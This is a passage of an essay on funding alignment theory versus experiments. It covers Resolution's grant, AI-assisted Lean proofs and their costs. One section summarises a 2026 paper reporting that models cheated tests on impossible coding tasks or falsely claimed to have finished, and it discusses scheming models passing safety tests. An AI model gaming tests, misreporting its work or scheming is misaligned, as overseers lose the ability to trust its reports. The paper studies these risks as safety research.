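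Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of UK AISI and had earlier worked at DeepMind, offers a better explanation in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly there, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But people at the companies easily come to think that this part of the research is the important part. He thinks that this, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, keeps their safety work within a "fairly narrow space of available strategies".

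Irving was about to start a nonprofit alignment research organisation when he wrote this, so he stood to gain if independent research looked valuable. But OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, describes a similar division of labour. It says that companies like itself are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry.

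Irving doesn't claim that the neglected strategies are all theoretical, and many surely involve experiments. But if he is right, theory is scarce inside companies mostly because of what their researchers find natural to work on. Cutting the compute budget wouldn't change those preferences, and it might even harm theoretical work, since the company researchers who can run large experiments are also the ones who can test a theorist's predictions on the strongest models.

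### Whether theorists could have used the money

The last premise holds only if there were theorists who were ready to work and lacked only funds. There is some evidence that there were. MATS's waiting list included 39 applicants who had chosen Theory, and MIRI's former theorists wanted to continue but found little funding.

Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, made an argument in 2022 that casts doubt on how much extra money could achieve. He divided alignment research into work that many people can do at the same time and work that has to happen in sequence. Observing how current systems behave is mostly the first kind, while finding the right concepts is mostly the second. Soares doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic ideas. He thought a new generation sometimes has to grow up with a half-finished framework before anyone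 can see past it.

In his toy model, alignment needs 900 researcher-years of parallel work and a sequence of thinking that takes 25 years, however many people join in. If the two go on at the same time and $N$ people do the parallel work, the problem takes

$$T = \max\left(25,\; \frac{900}{N}\right)$$

years. With 18 people, it takes 50 years. With 36, it takes 25, and a thirty-seventh person makes no difference. Soares thought that the field was already in the position where sequential thinking was the bottleneck.

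Soares's argument is often useful to people who want more theory, but it only partly supports the claim that experiments crowd theory out. If the bottleneck is thinking that has to be done in sequence, hiring more theorists doesn't shorten the sequence any more than hiring more experimenters does. The best use of money would then be to keep a few good theorists working without interruption. This is cheap by the field's standards, since 25 years of one theorist's work at $120,000 a year costs $3 million. Demski lost research time when MIRI closed his team, which shows that funding can interrupt this kind of work for reasons unrelated to experiments.

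More theorists might still help if nobody knows who will find the right concept. Suppose the discovery depends on luck, and each person working alone has the same chance of making it every year and would take 25 years on average. The first of ten people working independently would then succeed after 2.5 years on average. But if the discovery takes 25 years of steps that each build on the last, ten people starting together would all finish in year 25. Real conceptual work probably involves both. Soares himself wanted a larger network of researchers to work on theoretical directions like agent foundations, which he considered neglected.

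Soares was mainly concerned with theory losing time rather than funding. He was answering researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by pointing to benefits for alignment. Suppose artificial general intelligence is 26 years away and alignment theory needs 25 years of work that must be done in sequence. If these researchers bring artificial general intelligence two years closer, the theory comes too late, even if all 900 years of parallel work get done. An alignment experiment that also makes AI systems more capable could harm theory in this way without taking grant money from theorists. CAIS tries to limit the risk by excluding projects that improve general capabilities from its compute cluster. The size of the effect is unknown, because the 25 years are an illustration, and Soares considered even that figure optimistic.

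A common reply to Soares is that theory lacks money because funders avoid speculative agendas, not because theoretical work can't be sped up. The Alignment Project welcomed theory, but its terms give this reply some support. It recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, and it normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones. Applicants had to show that their work was feasible and would have tangible outputs, and they were less likely to succeed without a record of delivering relevant work. A complexity theorist with a well-defined lemma to prove could meet these conditions, but Altair would have found it harder because of his six-year horizon.

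Experiments crowd out theory only when a theorist's proposal was good enough to fund and lost because an experiment was more attractive. If a funder would have rejected a speculative proposal anyway, the theorist lost the money because of the funder's caution. The 41 unsuccessful proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist may well include a few cases of crowding out. Some funders do back ambitious theory on a large scale, as the $160 million for Resolution shows.

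### Are people scarcer than compute?

Money for compute may be misdirected if researchers find people harder to get than processors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and published the results in 2023. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success, as a priority for additional funding, and as a limit on which projects they took up. Lack of data was also a more common reason for rejecting a project than lack of compute.

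If researchers would spend extra money on people before processors, then moving money from compute to salaries would probably do more good, and heavy spending on compute looks wasteful. But they may call talent a constraint because they have money for a post and can't find anyone good enough to fill it. In that case, moving money to salaries would raise pay without adding many researchers. Each explanation is probably true for some groups, but the figures in the survey's summary don't distinguish a lack of money for hiring from a lack of suitable candidates.

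The researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough, and they more often chose additional compute as a top budget priority. This makes sense because people whose experiments fit on a laptop have no reason to ask for a cluster. The average answer therefore depends on who took part, and a survey of people who study frontier models could easily give the opposite result.

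When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, most respondents chose grant funding, though many also chose compute. CSET also warned that providing large amounts of compute could worsen existing inequalities, because heavy users may benefit most. Nearly all alignment theorists use little compute.

The survey covered AI researchers in general, and very few of them can have been alignment theorists. It also came before much of the recent growth in the size of experiments, so its respondents may now care more about compute. It is still evidence against the assumption that every kind of AI research is limited mainly by compute. For alignment, the best available comparison is MATS's interviews, which also pointed to a shortage of people, especially supervisors.

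### Prestige and publishable results

Experiments could also draw people away from theory without taking any money from it. An experimenter can often produce a paper in a few months, as most of the Anthropic fellows have. A doctoral student who needs publications to find a job may therefore choose experiments, even if she is slightly better at theory and could have been paid to do it. In the Roy model, publishable results raise $b_E$, the value she places on experimental work apart from pay and skill.

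Access to free compute can strengthen this incentive. CAIS reviews projects on its cluster three times a year, shortly after the submission deadlines of the machine-learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Researchers who want to continue must apply for an extension, and CAIS considers what they have produced while using the cluster. This is a sensible way to ration compute, but it also rewards projects that can produce something within four or eight months. A student who spends a year on a proof may have little to show at her next review.

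The effect will be strongest on people already in the machine-learning community. A number theorist gets his reputation from theorems, and his colleagues don't much care how many NeurIPS papers he has. For him, prestige may even favour alignment theory. Goldwasser and Yoshua Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and their presence on the Alignment Project's advisory board may persuade other mathematicians that the subject is respectable.

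Nobody seems to have measured whether prestige or free compute changes what alignment researchers choose to study. CAIS could test the effect of free compute fairly cheaply by comparing researchers it narrowly admitted to its cluster with those it narrowly rejected, much as the Norwegian study compared applicants on either side of a cut-off. If theory made up the same share of both groups' publications before they applied, but a noticeably smaller share for those with access two years later, the free compute would be the likely cause.

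## Theoretical work that needs compute

Theoretical work can need a lot of compute, because AI systems can now search for proofs and a long search uses a lot of processor time. The argument that experiments crowd out theory assumes that theorists need only a salary, which fits work like the backdoor proof but not these searches. Resolution, which launched in June 2026, expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which it says "means lots of tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models.

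### From a definition to a checked theorem

In an interview Reed (2026) recorded in June for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, said that AI companies train a model, have it generate data, train on that data, and repeat this in perhaps thousands of variations. He would like someone to reduce this process to a very simple mathematical model that still shows effects researchers have found in real systems. One is subliminal learning, in which a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too.

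With AI help, a theorist might work on this as follows:

1. She defines a round of training, a trait, and the strength of a trait.
2. An AI system proposes conjectures, tests them on small numerical cases, and drops those that fail.
3. It searches for a proof or a counterexample for each conjecture that is left.
4. It writes any proof it finds in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones.
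5. She judges whether the theorem matters for real training.

Suppose each round preserves a fraction $r$ of a trait's strength. After $n$ rounds, a trait that started at strength $x_0$ has strength $r^n x_0$, so it dies out if $r$ is below 1. With $r = 0.9$, it falls to a tenth of its original strength in about 22 rounds. Lean would quickly verify a proof of this. But the theorem is no use if $r$ varies from round to round in real models, and finding that out would take an experiment.

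The machine's part of the work, from proposing conjectures to writing the Lean proof, uses the compute. If each attempt at a proof costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected cost of a proof is $c/p$. At $5 an attempt and one success in 200, that is $1,000. If the conjecture is false, every attempt fails, so someone has to decide when to stop paying. Simple systems may be enough for many problems. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) presents a deliberately basic one, AxProverBase, which gets competitive results in several domains. Its developers consider low cost and ease of use essential for wider adoption of such tools.

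Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a machine can check whether a proof is correct, whereas an experiment that runs smoothly may still measure the wrong thing.

Formal mathematics has a version of the same problem. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for when an AI system writes a formal statement that passes Lean's checks but doesn't mean what the mathematician intended. For example, a theorist might want to prove that the honest side wins every debate of a certain type. If the AI system defines that type by two conditions that contradict each other, no such debate exists, and the theorem is trivially true. Lean accepts the proof, but it shows nothing about debate.

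People therefore have to read the statements, though not necessarily the proofs. *Lean Atlas* includes a tool, Lean Compass, that starts from a theorem and picks out the definitions that can change its meaning, leaving out everything that only the proof relies on. If a theorem about debate uses six definitions and its proof uses 400 lemmas, a reviewer can concentrate on the six definitions. The amount of review work depends on how complicated the claim is, and hardly at all on how long the machine took to prove it.

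### Two results from 2026

Resolution's founders cite the disproof of a famous conjecture as a sign that AI systems can now do mathematical research. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. An AI model disproved this in 2026. The founders call the result dramatic, but they don't say how much compute it took or who checked it.

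According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., has formalized another of Erdős's problems, number 1196 in a standard catalogue, in Lean. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches Erdős's question. Nobody seems to have published how much compute this result took either.

Erdős had stated both problems long before any AI system worked on them. In alignment, theorists usually have to find the precise question themselves. Mathematicians have begun to formalise some areas in Lean, which gives theorists in those areas a better starting point. *LeanMarathon* lists work on statistical learning theory, bounds on how well a trained system generalises, and reinforcement learning. A learning theorist can build on this work, but someone like Altair, who is still looking for a definition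 of optimisation, may have little for a proof checker to check.

### What an assisted theorem might cost

The costs of real results are missing, so a hypothetical example is needed to illustrate how compute could change a theorist's budget. As before, a theorist costs $120,000 a year with overheads, or $60 an hour for 2,000 hours. Suppose she needs 500 hours to prove a theorem on her own, and an AI system can do part of the work for $10,000 of compute per theorem.

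| Share of her work that AI takes over | Her hours per theorem | Theorems per year | Cost per theorem | Yearly cost, with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Half | 250 | 8 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Nine-tenths | 50 | 40 | $13,000 | $520,000 |

As the AI system does more of the work, the cost per theorem falls but the cost of employing each theorist rises. A theorist with half of her work automated costs slightly more than the experimenter on small open models, who cost $186,000. With nine-tenths automated, she costs far more than the experimenter who queries frontier models, who cost $342,000. The usual rule that theorists are cheap could therefore stop being true.

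Automation can't raise her output without limit if she has to do some of the work herself. If a fraction $f$ of her time goes on choosing definitions and judging results, and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast, she works

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

times as fast overall. With $f = 1/2$, even instant proofs would only double her output. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If they are right, $f$ is large, and the last row of the table is too optimistic for alignment theory.

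### Resolution's plan and its grant

Resolution expects its early automation to look more like ordinary AI-assisted programming than an autonomous system that solves long lists of problems. People and models would gradually build up a large body of work together. Much of this work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding assistants and having one company's model check the work of another's. The founders warn that their theories will be simplified, so an experiment could make them more confident even in a formally proved result.

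In a later announcement, Resolution confirms that Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and need for compute. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmation and is so far the only funder. The money will pay for tokens for mathematical reasoning and processors for small and medium experiments, but not for large training runs.

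The announcement doesn't give the grant's duration or its split between people and compute. The founders aim for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. As a rough calculation, if 60 people cost $400,000 each a year, three years of staff would cost $72 million. The base grant would then leave $36 million for everything else, or $200,000 per person per year, slightly more than Anthropic's compute allowance for fellows. The conditional part would raise that to nearly $490,000. Resolution may grow faster than it first planned, since a listing by Effective Altruism for a $198,000-a-year operations job has a figure of more than 60 staff within six months.

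Money may not be enough to get the best models. Resolution's founders expect that some frontier models will not be widely available for long periods, and that AI companies may refuse to share them with groups that lack strong security. They give this as one reason for building a large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. Such a restriction would be new for theorists, whose traditional tools, such as pen and paper, are available to anyone.

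### Whom Resolution hires

Resolution's seven founders all come from UK AISI's alignment team or Timaeus, and more researchers from both are joining them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wants machine-learning engineers and hopes for a decent number of very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He values creativity in finding definitions more than knowledge of deep mathematics, because he thinks shallow mathematics would give faster progress.

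Resolution also employs people from the most abstract part of alignment theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the team's members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Garrabrant and Demski had worked independently since leaving MIRI, so neither gave up an empirical post to join.

The team is joining partly to find out whether AI can speed up its research. Gillen says it isn't clear how much AI will help. He also worried that a group trying to automate alignment research might make AI systems more capable. His best guess is that Resolution will use existing models well and avoid automation research that could improve AI in general.

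The hiring extends beyond mathematics to philosophy. Resolution's job notice, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, describes projects on questions such as what honesty means and which research people can delegate to models. Some projects will be mainly conceptual, and others will involve experimenters. Empirical groups could lose people to Resolution, whose posts for engineers and experimenters pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer.

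### Could anyone spend $100 million on useful mathematics?

In May 2026, shortly before the launch, Yudhister Kumar argued online that the field was unprepared for proofs that are easy to produce. He expected that by the first quarter of 2027 an OpenAI model would be able to prove almost any precisely stated theorem more efficiently than nearly every human expert. He thought AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, and cited forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive at the end of 2028. On this view, people's ability to verify AI systems would grow faster than the systems' ability to improve AI for perhaps a year or two.

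To make use of that period, researchers need ways to turn safety questions into precise statements, software that gets good proofs out of models, and organisations that can spend large sums well. Kumar believed that almost nobody was building a system that could turn more than $100 million of compute credits into mathematics relevant to safety, though he named a few partial exceptions, including ARIA. An AI-generated estimate put their total funding at between $105 million and $145 million, including $79 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Resolution's grant alone is larger than that total, so this part of his argument soon became outdated, although the grant also has to pay for salaries and experiments.

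Kumar thought that talent and organisations were in shorter supply than money, and the example above supports him. At $10,000 of compute per theorem, $100 million would pay for 10,000 theorems. If each took 50 hours of a theorist's time, the work would take 250 researcher-years, or about nine years for the 28 theorists in McAleese's broad count.

Several commenters thought the main difficulty comes before the mathematics starts. One wrote that people have no systematic way to turn a scientific or philosophical problem into a mathematical one, and that finding the right formulation usually gets them most of the way to an answer. This commenter knew of almost no precisely stated problem whose solution would help much with the risks of advanced AI. Another imagined an AI system that can prove almost anything but can't invent good concepts. People would find it hard to distinguish from a system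 that can do both until they solved problems it had failed to solve. This second commenter thought alignment needs better concepts more than it needs guarantees.

Kumar agreed that concepts are needed, but replied that making proofs easy to produce would also help people find those concepts. A game theorist could work out the equilibria of many more games, and a philosopher could quickly see what a proposed principle implies. He thought some questions, such as how to break a neural network into circuits, are already fairly close to a precise form, while others are much too far from one.

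Altair's bottle cap shows that this reply answers only part of the objection. An AI system could tell him within minutes that his latest definition of optimisation counts the cap as an optimiser, and list 50 other odd cases. He could then test ten definitions in the time one takes him now. But he would still have to decide whether each odd case is a fault in the definition, so faster testing lowers $f$ in the formula above without bringing it to zero. The objection is strongest for questions where nobody has even a poor definition to test.

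Another commenter doubted that theory would favour safety, because it has contributed little to deep learning over the past twenty years and, if it starts to work, could produce better training methods as easily as safer systems. The reply was that developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas safety measures have to work every time. Safety may therefore benefit more from theory, but a company could still use the same theorem to build a stronger model.

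### Errors that a proof checker can't catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research. They argue that the AI systems doing the research could produce a convincing but false assessment that the next model is safe, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work.

They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts can reasonably disagree. For example, proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding what it implies about a real AI system is a fuzzy one, and people can be systematically wrong about such questions. If developers train an AI researcher on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones they miss. Some may also be unlike any a person would make. For instance,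 an AI system might give a file a name that lets the model under test tell it is being tested for scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues support this worry with results from 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Requiring a formal proof protects against this kind of dishonesty, since Lean rejects a claim that lacks a valid proof. It also catches the plausible but false proofs that models sometimes write in ordinary language.

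Lean is no protection against assumptions that many results share. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. A safe model passes every one of ten tests, and a scheming model passes each with probability one half. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes them all. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

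$$\frac{0.9 \times 2^{-10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

Ten theorems can share an assumption, for example about how a human judge behaves in a debate, and Lean would accept all ten proofs even if that assumption were false. AI systems that do research make this problem worse if they are copies of one model, because they would tend to miss the same errors. They also produce a lot of work quickly, so reviewers have less time for each result.

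In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on later correction, because the first sign of a wrong safety assessment might be the release of a dangerous model. They propose training AI systems on easier tasks and learning to predict when that training will carry over to harder ones, or splitting hard judgements into parts that people can check. They regard both as unsolved problems.

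Irving and Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, co-founded Resolution. Their doubts about automation are more credible because their plan depends on automation, though a new research organisation also benefits if people believe the problem is hard and neglected. Resolution cites the paper in its launch announcement and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

The paper's argument applies much more strongly to an AI system that decides whether a model is safe than to one that proves a lemma for a theorist who understands the statement, so it doesn't rule out useful AI help with theory. Bowkis and colleagues also list dividing resources between research directions as a hard-to-supervise task, so a group can't simply trust an AI system's answer about how to split its budget between theory and experiments.

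### Competition for processors

There is good evidence that theorists have started to ask for compute. Resolution's grant pays for tokens for reasoning, and part of it depends on compute needs. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* lists improving Resolution's system for allocating compute as a possible project for a fellow, and an organisation needs such a system when its researchers want more compute than it can give them. However, nobody has published how much compute theorists use, so the claim that theory will become a large user is a forecast.

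If the forecast is right, theory could take resources from experiments. Irving says that extra spending on tokens or processors usually brings strongly diminishing returns, which is one reason Resolution won't put everything into a single research area. Suppose a group has one unit of compute, and that $x$ units produce an output of $\sqrt{x}$ in theory or $2\sqrt{x}$ in experiments. When only experimenters can use compute, they get all of it and produce 2. Once theorists can use it too, total output is highest when they get a fifth. Experimental output then falls to about 1.8, which gives experimenters reason to complain, even though total output rises to about 2.2.

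Theorists who use models to search for proofs can use earmarked compute credits too. Whether there are enough for both them and experimenters depends on how much each person uses. In the earlier example, the Alignment Project had £5 million of credits and 100 experimenter-years. If each experimenter used £18,000, £3.2 million would be left. That would cover more than 50 theorists with half their work automated (about £60,000 of compute each), but only ten with nine-tenths automated (about £300,000 each). At the lower level of use, theorists could use credits that used to be worthless to them, and experimenters would lose nothing. This assumes the credits can pay for models good enough to find the proofs.

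Resolution's grant doesn't show that theory is taking money from experiments. The grant is about 13 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, so the foundation's total budget for such work has clearly grown. Nobody outside the foundation knows what it would otherwise have done with the money.

### Fewer people per theorem

The claim that theory will need fewer people per theorem has some support from pure mathematics, where models have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. For alignment, the claim is still a forecast. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours models save a theorist, and Gillen, whose team is about to try, doesn't know what to expect.

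Even if the forecast is correct, theory may not need fewer people overall. Funders may want more theorems when each one costs less, and so far hiring has increased alongside automation. At its target size, Resolution alone could employ more people than McAleese's broad count includes for all of alignment theory, though many of its staff will be engineers, experimenters and managers.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which non-experts work with an AI model on a research problem that has recently been solved but that the model hasn't seen. By varying the size of the team and the way people review the model's work, researchers could learn how many people it takes to reach the right answer reliably.

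### Who becomes scarce

If machines write the proofs, there may be a shortage of people who can choose the problems and check what the answers mean. Timaeus reports a bottleneck in checking AI work, which is some evidence for this. Employers also expect higher demand for Connectors, but that is only a forecast. The shortage might not last long if models learn to judge problems well, and Irving expects them to improve at such tasks with only a short delay.

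Until then, theoretical and empirical groups would compete for more of the same people. Someone who can tell whether a formal definition of honesty fits real models could also tell whether an evaluation measures honesty. A mathematician whose main strength is finding long proofs would be less useful to a theoretical group than before.

The supply of people with good research judgement could also shrink. Resolution's founders write that people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. Beginners in theoretical research have usually gained some of that experience by proving minor lemmas, the work AI systems take over most easily. Resolution has decided not to train such beginners for now and admits that this may hurt them. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers, but only after recruiting more experienced ones.
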